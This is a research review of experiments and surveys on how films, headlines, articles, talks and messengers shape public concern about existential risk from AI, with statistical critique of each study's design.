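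Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2025), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI". Their method could easily have biased the result. They searched for phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes" and accepted only articles about the influence of negative stereotypes, so research on friendly robots was less likely to be included. They also summarised the studies in words without pooling effect sizes, which makes "significantly" hard to interpret.

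The best evidence for the claim is Liang and Lee's 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans. According to Pintér, they found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after adjusting for demographic differences. But people who are already afraid may choose to watch more science fiction. Riek and colleagues also found that people who had seen more robot films felt warmer toward robots.

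The experiments give less support to the claim that fear of AI depends heavily on *The Terminator*. Bingaman and colleagues showed several hundred Americans pictures of a Terminator and found no effect from the pictures alone. Young and Carpenter reminded people of killer-robot films and found an effect only among devoted fans. If the claim were true, we would expect these treatments to bring out at least some fear in the wider public, but they had no detectable effect there.

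A slower effect is harder to rule out. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, about thirty years before the first of these experiments. If the film had already spread fear through the whole public, neither the experiments nor the surveys of viewers could have detected it.

*The Terminator* may have shaped what people picture more than how afraid they are. Many of the Budapest students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed thought of it first when they imagined a bad future with AI. They seldom treated it as a forecast, but they thought milder versions of the problems in such films could become real. If the film gave them that expectation, it could as easily have made them less worried about extinction as more.

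The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger makes a different objection, which Pintér summarises. After interviewing scientists and policymakers, Kitzinger argued that blaming science fiction for public fear gives them an excuse not to answer the public's actual concerns. Young and Carpenter's survey gives some support to this view. When asked to explain their opposition to autonomous weapons in their own words, only a few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people are poor judges of where their ideas came from, as the Budapest interviews suggest.

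## Experiments with news headlines and risk messages

Headlines and short articles that warn about AI make people rate the risk higher, at least in the minutes after reading, but the effect is usually small. Several of the researchers who ran these experiments asked directly about existential risk, unlike those who studied films and stories. They could therefore test a complaint critics have made since 2023, that talk of a future catastrophe makes people care less about the harm AI does now.

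### The distraction hypothesis

A few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Other critics said such warnings help technology companies by drawing attention away from products already on sale.

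The complaint is that talk about existential risk has effects, such as more hype and investment in AI and a bigger public role for technology executives, and that these effects distract from the harm AI is causing today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes both parts of this argument. It argues that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype and investment, and that more investment doesn't have to stop anyone from dealing with current harms. It allows that some distraction is possible when speakers discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down present problems.

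Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The hypothesis is that people who have just read about AI causing human extinction take biased software, misinformation or job losses less seriously. Much of the concern about distraction involves what happens in companies, newsrooms and governments, which surveys can't measure well.

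### Three experiments with headlines

The last and largest of the three experiments took place on 13 June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 4,800 Americans on Prolific, balanced for ideology and gender, and excluded anyone who had taken part in the first two. One group read five headlines, each with the story's opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the stories, which were based on real news, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

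Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, in random order. For each statement, they judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem (which the researchers call capability), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They rated all three on a scale from 1 to 10, and also rated capability on a scale from 1 to 5.

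The earlier experiments had the same structure. In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the capability question might mix how likely something is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately.

The table shows how reading the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

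| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February, US | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | June, US | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June, US | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February, US | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | June, US | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, US | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
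| Likelihood of present harms | May, US and UK | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, US | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, US and UK | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June, US | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure accounts for the 69 hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. With a threshold of one in twenty, three or four of those would look true by chance even if the headlines did nothing.

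The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3% of the range and was no longer significant after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi had also come to trust the ten-point rating the least.

There is little sign that headlines about catastrophe distract people from present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, and in February the headlines also clearly made people see AI as more capable of causing such harms. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in May in how serious people thought present harms would be. Deepfakes might seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The drop narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and it did not reappear in June.

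A result that is "not significant" can still hide a real effect, so it's worth working out how large a drop the June experiment could have missed. A P value of 0.45 means the estimate was about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was roughly

$$\frac{0.11}{0.755} \approx 0.15$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.4. The same calculation for likelihood gives a lower end that is also about −0.2. Among Americans on Prolific, then, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered either rating by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. For Britons the case is weaker. They took part only in the May experiment, which is where the drop appeared, and the June experiment can't show whether it came from the British half.

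Whatever they had read, people rated existential risks well below present harms for capability and likelihood, but about equal to them for impact. The equal impact ratings are odd, because a catastrophe for humanity would presumably also eliminate people's jobs. Perhaps people gave lower impact ratings to outcomes they found hard to believe.

Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as being about concern, but none of the three ratings measures how worried people are. Someone could think misinformation is just as likely as before and still spend less time worrying about it. The experiment also gives people plenty of time to consider every risk, because the questionnaire covers each one in turn. In ordinary life, someone who has spent ten minutes on an article about extinction may not get around to the one about biased hiring software. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes drew the modest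 conclusion that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily losing sight of current ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between causes, even if the public can worry about both.

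### Frightening, hopeful and dated warnings

The tone of a warning affects how much it raises the perceived risk. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Three groups each read a different article about the risk, and a control group read none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

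The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% chose the top of a seven-point scale ("extremely high"), compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that gap is nearly four standard errors. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low."

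People also found the frightening article less credible than the others, and Johanna's analysis suggests that this weakened its effect. The analysis depends on what people said about their emotions and the article, so it has the same weakness as the indirect effect in the *Robot and Frank* experiment. The study also used only one article for each tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways that mattered. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

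Telling people that the danger is close seems to do less. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned people to read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines made people only slightly more worried. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

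One possible reason is that people had already heard many forecasts about AI and jobs, while a warning about human extinction was newer. This is speculation, because the experiments used different texts and questions, but it would fit the idea from the research on personalised scenarios that messages change attitudes most when people haven't settled on a view.

### Which warning people say would make them act

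In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners will not get people to act by warning of extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want regulation that would also reduce existential risk. They deserve credit for reporting a poor result for the extinction messages, although it also supported a case they had already made from psychology and opinion polls.

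On 20 and 21 October 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans, using quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the country. They wrote eighteen messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered fifteen questions, and in each one picked the strongest and the weakest of four randomly chosen messages. A message counted as "mobilising" if people said it was the most likely to get them to act, for example by writing to their representative or signing a petition. The researchers did not offer participants a petition to sign.

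The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It stops people from giving every message a high mark. A simple version of the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as strongest} - \text{times picked as weakest}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked at random, every message would score about zero. Each question produces one "strongest" and one "weakest" pick, so the pluses and minuses cancel out across the whole set. Some theme would therefore come last even if all eighteen messages would have prompted people to contact their representatives.

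Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, which also had the most consistent scores. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The message about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

With three messages per theme, one badly written message can pull down a theme's average. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about zero instead of well below without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". The existential risk messages ranked last more consistently across groups, but there were also only three of them. Trippenbach and colleagues say that more messages need testing.

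They explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that people thought extinction less likely than job losses, as participants did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and so saw less reason to write to anyone about it.

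A British trial produced a similar ranking. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction mobilised people least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on campaigning. The essay also cites the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, which drew only about 300 people. That is weak evidence about the message, because turnout also depends on money, organisation and how many people have heard of the group.

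These results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's because the two studies made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read about catastrophe with people who had not, and found that the readers thought AI more dangerous. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and asked people to choose between warnings. A woman who reads about extinction might raise her estimate of that risk from 2 to 3 out of 10 while rating the risk to jobs at 7. The headline experiment would count her change as an effect, but she might still pick the extinction message as the weakest every time she saw it. In both studies, people took present harms more seriously than existential ones.

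Winning a MaxDiff test doesn't show that a message changes anyone's mind either. Jobs were the winning theme, but Menon and Zhang's warnings about jobs barely made people more worried. In focus groups for the message test, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They tended to see retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

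Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that describing AI with words like "thinks" and "decides" had almost no immediate effect on people's opinions of it. Some critics of AI coverage argue that such words lead people to overestimate AI systems and fear them more.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science on Prolific. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others read about recommendation systems like the one that suggests films on Netflix. The researchers edited the articles on each subject into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other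 said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants took a short comprehension test after each article, and the researchers dropped those who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815 of the 900 people.

The researchers compared how answers changed with each of the two versions on thirteen measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether its effect on society is good or bad. They used Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Bayes factors help in interpreting a null result, because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish between no effect and a study too small to detect one. A Bayes factor near 1 favors neither hypothesis, and the usual threshold for evidence is at least 3.

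With the two subjects combined, the evidence favoured no difference on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would be as good as human teachers. For the articles on language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on only seven measures. Loss of control, the measure closest to existential risk, was among the inconclusive ones. The researchers could also have missed small effects that build up over years of reading.

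A fifth group, of 97 people, showed that the questions could detect a change. They read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers, including a newspaper report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change and are a poor guide to its size. Because the same people answered before and after reading, some of the change may be a demand effect.

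Even these readers did not clearly become more afraid of losing control of AI, which is surprising because the articles were about that danger. The sample may have been too small to detect a change. Everyone also answered the same set of questions about loss of control before reading and a second, different set afterwards, so a rise in fear could have gone unnoticed if people were less inclined to agree with the second set. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content probably matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

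### Who delivers the warning

Campaigners have worked hard to get famous scientists and the heads of AI companies to sign their letters, assuming that these signatures make a warning more convincing. Few experiments have tested this, and none of the well-designed ones used warnings about extinction.

The best of these experiments is about the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or negative message about AI's environmental impact, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. Participants then rated the effect they expected AI to have on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered their expectations for the environment by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised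 them by about 20 points in either case. The messenger made a difference to only one outcome, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge, and that could easily be chance because the study measured so many outcomes.

This comparison was mild because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both messages rested on the authority of science. People may not respond in the same way to a scientist, a company head and a senator. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the messenger also did not matter, although its four types of messenger differed in knowledge and trustworthiness.

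The negative message about the environment also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although the message was about energy use. The positive message had no such effect. A warning about one kind of harm seems to make people think worse of AI generally, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

The messenger could matter more for messages about extinction. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt that AI scientists are prudent. When company heads warn about their own products, listeners could take the warning as an honest admission or as advertising for how powerful the product is.

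Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that the response depends on politics. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they listened. In July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in. The firm reports that the new script was much more persuasive and that catastrophic risk no longer sounded like scaremongering to participants.

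The participants also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films and series after hearing about Hugging Face, perhaps because Engagious had mentioned science fiction in the August script. Their comments still show how people might use films they already know to make sense of a news event.

Engagious did not assign people at random to hear one script or the other, so the comparison isn't an experiment. It also changed other parts of the script between July and August, such as replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. A handful of focus groups can't show how common a reaction is. The finding is a good hypothesis for a randomised test of two scripts that differ only in whether the evidence comes from company heads or a real incident.

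In a Chinese experiment, Zhang (2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*) showed 635 adults a mock post about a risk from AI on the social network Weibo. The post appeared to come from scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Zhang measured fear of AI and changes in trust, and has published the raw data, but the dataset's description gives no results. With about 106 people per messenger, a difference between any two messengers would have to exceed about a quarter of a standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance. That is a large effect for a single post, so a null result would not tell us much.

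No experiment seems to have compared a politician with a scientist as the source of a warning about extinction. Such a comparison would be useful because a politician's warning could turn concern about AI into a partisan issue.

### How much would happen outside a survey

People in these experiments pay closer attention than newspaper readers usually do. Hou and colleagues had participants read on a webpage that blocked copying and then gave them a test. Zhang kept the Weibo post on screen for forty seconds. Hoes and Gilardi showed people five headlines in a row with the same message and no rebuttal.

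Headlines may have less effect in everyday life than in survey experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one openly persuasive conversation with an AI assistant, held within a survey, moved 1,406 people's opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When an assistant that people used for ordinary tasks tried to persuade them subtly over eight weeks, the effect was about a tenth as large. If headlines lost as much of their effect, the 0.28-point shift that Hoes and Gilardi found would fall to about 0.03 points, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The comparison is rough because the two chatbot treatments differed in openness as well as setting, and news coverage of AI is often far from subtle.

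People also answered the questions while the text was still fresh, which probably inflates the effects.

Most participants came from Prolific or other paid panels, so they were not typical of the country. In Hou and colleagues' sample, the median age was 37, and 43% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, while 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican. If conservatives respond differently to warnings, as they did in the focus groups, the average effect in such a sample will differ from the national average. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) used a better sample in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. They ran an experiment with AI news on 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel, but focused on trust rather than existential risk.

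It is also unclear whether a change in attitude leads to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to persuade 14,779 people on a range of issues, and recorded whether they signed real petitions or gave money to charity. The chatbots changed both attitudes and behaviour, but the study found no evidence that the conversations with the largest effect on attitudes also had the largest effect on behaviour. A headline that raises concern may therefore be a poor choice for a campaign that needs signatures. The message test used people's predictions of what would make them act, which measure neither attitudes nor behaviour, and did not check them against signatures on a real petition.

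## Before-and-after tests of articles, videos and a book talk

After seeing a real article, video or talk about existential risk from AI, people put the chance of extinction about 6 to 8 percentage points higher, on average, than they did just before. The material is more natural than most experimental material, because much of it had already reached large audiences. But none of these tests had a control group, and people who want the public to take the risk more seriously ran or helped run all of them except one public debate.

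### Ten articles and videos

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory tested ten articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults, 50 for each item. Otto Barten (2023) describes the results in *Paper Summary*. The items included a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a 500-word explainer from Vox and three Dutch newspaper articles. Participants, recruited on Prolific, answered questions, read or watched one item, and answered the same questions again.

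One of Georgiadis's questions was the Observatory's open question about events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Georgiadis counted a person's awareness as having risen if they named AI only the second time they were asked, or ranked it higher than before. Awareness rose for 40% of people on average, and for 26% to 64% depending on the item. People's mean estimate of the probability of extinction from AI in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

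The awareness result is hard to interpret because an article about AI wiping out humanity is the kind of reminder that the Observatory designed its question to avoid. Naming AI a few minutes later may only show that a person read the article. The number of people who did not name AI is more surprising. Only about 7% had named it beforehand, so roughly half of the participants still listed three other dangers after seeing a warning about AI.

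For perceived probability, Georgiadis also recorded whether each person's estimate had risen. In a comment on the summary, Vasco Grilo objected that this measure counts a fall as no effect and a small rise the same as a large one. The 6.8-point rise avoids both problems because it averages all the changes. The awareness figures leave out people who moved AI down their list, but there can't have been many, because so few had named it at first.

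Fifty people per item is also very few. If every item had raised awareness for 40% of people in general, the standard error for each would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

or 6.9 points, and the best and worst of ten such items would differ by about 21 points through luck alone. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably did work better than others. The best was about 3.5 standard errors above the average. The worst was 2 below it, which is not unusual for the lowest of ten.

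It is much harder to say why an item worked. The CNN clip did especially well, and one commenter attributed this to Hawking's prestige. Another, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that most of the clip is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results. Barten also reports that videos did better than articles by 4.8 points, but all three Dutch items were articles, so that comparison partly reflects a difference between countries.

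### Seven more, and trust in the outlet

The Observatory ran a second test in April 2023 with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. It added a question about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, and one about a moratorium on AI training. The table shows the share of people whose awareness rose, and the rise in the mean answer to the other two questions.

| Item | Awareness rose for | Perceived probability | Concern (0–10) |
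|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | 52% | about +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 52% | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |
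| Fox News, video on the White House response | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets have more influence. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups.

Most of the ranking could be luck. If seven items were equally effective and 50 people saw each, the highest and lowest awareness figures would typically differ by about 19 points, and these differed by 22. Luck is a less likely explanation for the two Fox News items coming last together. Even if Barten and Yampolskiy's article did no better than Fox, the five other items would average 45%, about 2.7 standard errors above Fox's 30%.

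But trust in the outlet is only one way in which the Fox items differed from the rest. One of them was a clip about how the White House was responding to concerns, which is a different thing from an expert arguing that the concerns are justified. The results for perceived probability also fit the trust explanation badly. The largest rise and one of the two smallest came from articles in the same magazine, Time, and the Fox News video did as well as The Economist. What the writer argued probably mattered more than where the piece appeared. Yudkowsky's article called for shutting AI development down, and few people would have read anything like it before. (Barten, to his credit, published results in which his own article came close to last.)

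The mean can also rise when only a few people change their estimates. If 8 people out of 50 raise theirs by 50 points and the other 42 don't change theirs, the mean rises by 8 points. The median estimate changed least for CNN, both Fox items and Barten and Yampolskiy's article, and the Observatory suggests that a small number of very high answers caused some of the rises in the mean.

Longer articles seemed to raise awareness more than shorter ones. Longer videos seemed to as well, though less clearly. The pattern is weak because the two tests covered only 14 items. A *Washington Post* opinion piece raised awareness much less than a Salon article of about the same length.

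### What the test itself adds

Participants in these tests could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. A paid participant estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction, reads a warning that it might, and then answers the same question again. Some will raise their answer to be helpful, or because giving the same number twice might look as if they hadn't read the article. Others will remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. I expect the first tendency is stronger, but these tests can't show whether it is.

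A control group would help. If half the participants had read an article on another subject between the two sets of questions, the researchers could have subtracted the control group's change from the readers' change:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{readers}_{\text{after}} - \text{readers}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{control}_{\text{after}} - \text{control}_{\text{before}})$$

If a control group that read about gardening had raised its estimates by 2 points just from thinking about the question twice, the 6.8-point rise in the first test would shrink to 4.8. Subtracting the control group's rise would not remove all of the demand effect, because that group would feel no pressure to become more afraid of AI.

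Comparing the items with each other is a partial substitute. All ten groups in the first test answered the same questions, so the pressure to please the researchers was probably similar in each and can't explain why one item raised awareness for 64% of people and another for 26%.

The randomised headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give another rough check on the before-and-after tests. As a share of each scale's range, headlines about existential risk moved ratings by 3% to 7%, while the April items raised concern by 7% to 15%. A larger change in the April test is plausible even without a demand effect, because people saw a full article or video instead of a headline and rated their worry instead of AI's capability. The before-and-after tests probably get the direction of the change right but overstate its size.

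The average would not apply to the whole country. Commenting on the first test, Peter Wildeford warned that unweighted Prolific samples are liberal and highly educated, and that 74% voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

### An hour at Harvard

The talk that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 was a much longer exposure, and they were also the two people on stage. Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI.

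Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the mean perceived probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which is a single step on the answer scale. The middle answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk, which the researchers counted as 50%, and in the 60–80% range afterwards, which they counted as 70%.

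Because there was no answer between 40% and 60%, the median could only stay where it was or jump. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more beforehand and 45 had done so afterwards, one person's change of answer would have raised the median by 20 points. The mean is a better summary here, and so is the share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher. That share rose from 57% to 65%, an increase of about seven people.

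The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a split of 29 to 6 would be very rare. But the split doesn't show why they changed. The researchers had told the audience that they would compare answers from before and after the event, so people knew the researchers were looking for a change. The poll was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to please the speaker. Another 54 people kept their answer, which also suggests the pressure was not overwhelming.

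People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. The four groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people. Perhaps the arguments were new to them, while the others had already taken them into account.

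Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known "before today", which leaves room for another explanation. People who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known little, while people who had heard nothing new may have felt like experts. Being persuaded would then affect which group people put themselves in. Asking the question at the start would have avoided this. Two of the ten experts moved down, which is too few to show a trend.

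The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and people who changed their estimate tended to gain confidence. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine belief change, but an hour with an articulate speaker could have the same effect whether or not the argument is sound. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority was already too high to rise much, but *strong* agreement went from 73% to 85%.

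This audience was unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question, however, did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched audience agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

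The comparison also leaves out 40 people who answered the first survey but not the second. If they left early or lost interest, they may have been the least persuaded. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise across everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

### When the other side gets equal time

Kestin raised objections with Soares but was not debating him. In a public debate in June 2023, the two sides had equal standing. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience swung 3 points against the motion, according to the organiser's record of the event, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

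That change is small and may not be real. The voting system reportedly broke down at the end, and the organiser collected the second vote by email, so different people may have voted the second time. A yes-or-no vote also can't show that someone moved from 30% to 45%. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that hearing about existential risk raises people's estimates in every setting. The Observatory's participants and the Harvard audience mostly heard one side.

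Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but a 3-point swing doesn't show that, because a swing is a net figure. If 10% of the audience had moved against the motion and 7% had moved toward it, the swing would be 3 points, but 17% would have changed their minds. At Harvard, 39% of the matched audience changed their answer, which the researchers know only because they could match each person's two answers.

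### Asking people whether they changed

Noah Wilson believes that a mass movement is needed to make AI safe and wanted to know whether short explanations could help build one. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 79% of participants became more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and about 80% became more supportive of regulating AI. Participants took an average of three minutes, including the time spent answering the questions and entering payment details. The test did not measure their views beforehand.

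Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. The texts covered experts' warnings, the tendency of AI systems to pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Everyone then answered the question "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI". The story scored highest, but with about 25 people per text, the differences could have been due to chance. Because everyone read a text, the random assignment can show only whether one text had more effect than another, not whether any of them had an effect.

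The answer scale also favored reports of more concern. It had one option for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern (slightly, moderately or much more). Someone clicking at random would have had a 60% chance of reporting more concern. Participants clearly weren't clicking at random, since only 2% said they were less concerned, but the 79% who reported more concern is a less impressive result when compared with 60% than with zero.

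The larger problem is that people are bad at reporting how their own attitudes have changed. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found that when a survey asks how something changed people's attitudes, many report their current attitude instead of how much it changed. A man who has worried about AI for years may choose "much more concerned" after reading a short text he already agreed with, to show that he is very concerned. Asking people for their current opinion first substantially reduced this exaggeration.

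Graham and Coppock recommend instead asking people what their attitude would have been if they had not known the information, then comparing that answer with their present attitude. The polling company SurveyMonkey tried both this method and a direct question about change to measure concern about COVID after a new variant emerged. With the direct question, 39% were counted as more concerned and 16% as less concerned. With the alternative, the shares were 17% and 8%. If Wilson's figure shrank in the same proportion as the share who were more concerned, 79% would become about 34%. The proportion may be different for AI, but the COVID result gives an idea of how much the wording can matter.

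Even the better wording requires people to imagine what they would have thought without reading the text. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2022) prefers to ask the same question at different times, as the Observatory and the Harvard researchers did. Their results make Wilson's look implausible. An hour with Soares led 33% of the matched audience to raise their estimate, and it would be odd if three minutes of reading had done more than twice as much. The measures differ, and the Harvard ranges were too wide to detect small changes, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

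Wilson's sample adds another demand effect. Of the 100 participants, 80 came from Prolific and 20 were friends and family, whom Wilson thanks for putting up with months of conversation about AI risk. The friends and family knew who had written the survey and what answer would please him.

Wilson could have run a better test by giving some participants no text and asking everyone how concerned they were, without mentioning change. Detecting a modest effect would have taken a few hundred participants instead of 100. This would have cost little more, since Wilson paid about $126 for those 80 people.

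### Readers of the book and viewers of the film

No one appears to have published a survey of readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or of audiences before and after *The AI Doc*. The Harvard talk is the closest thing to a test of the book, but it tested a 13-minute summary and a conversation, and the audience did not need to have read the book.

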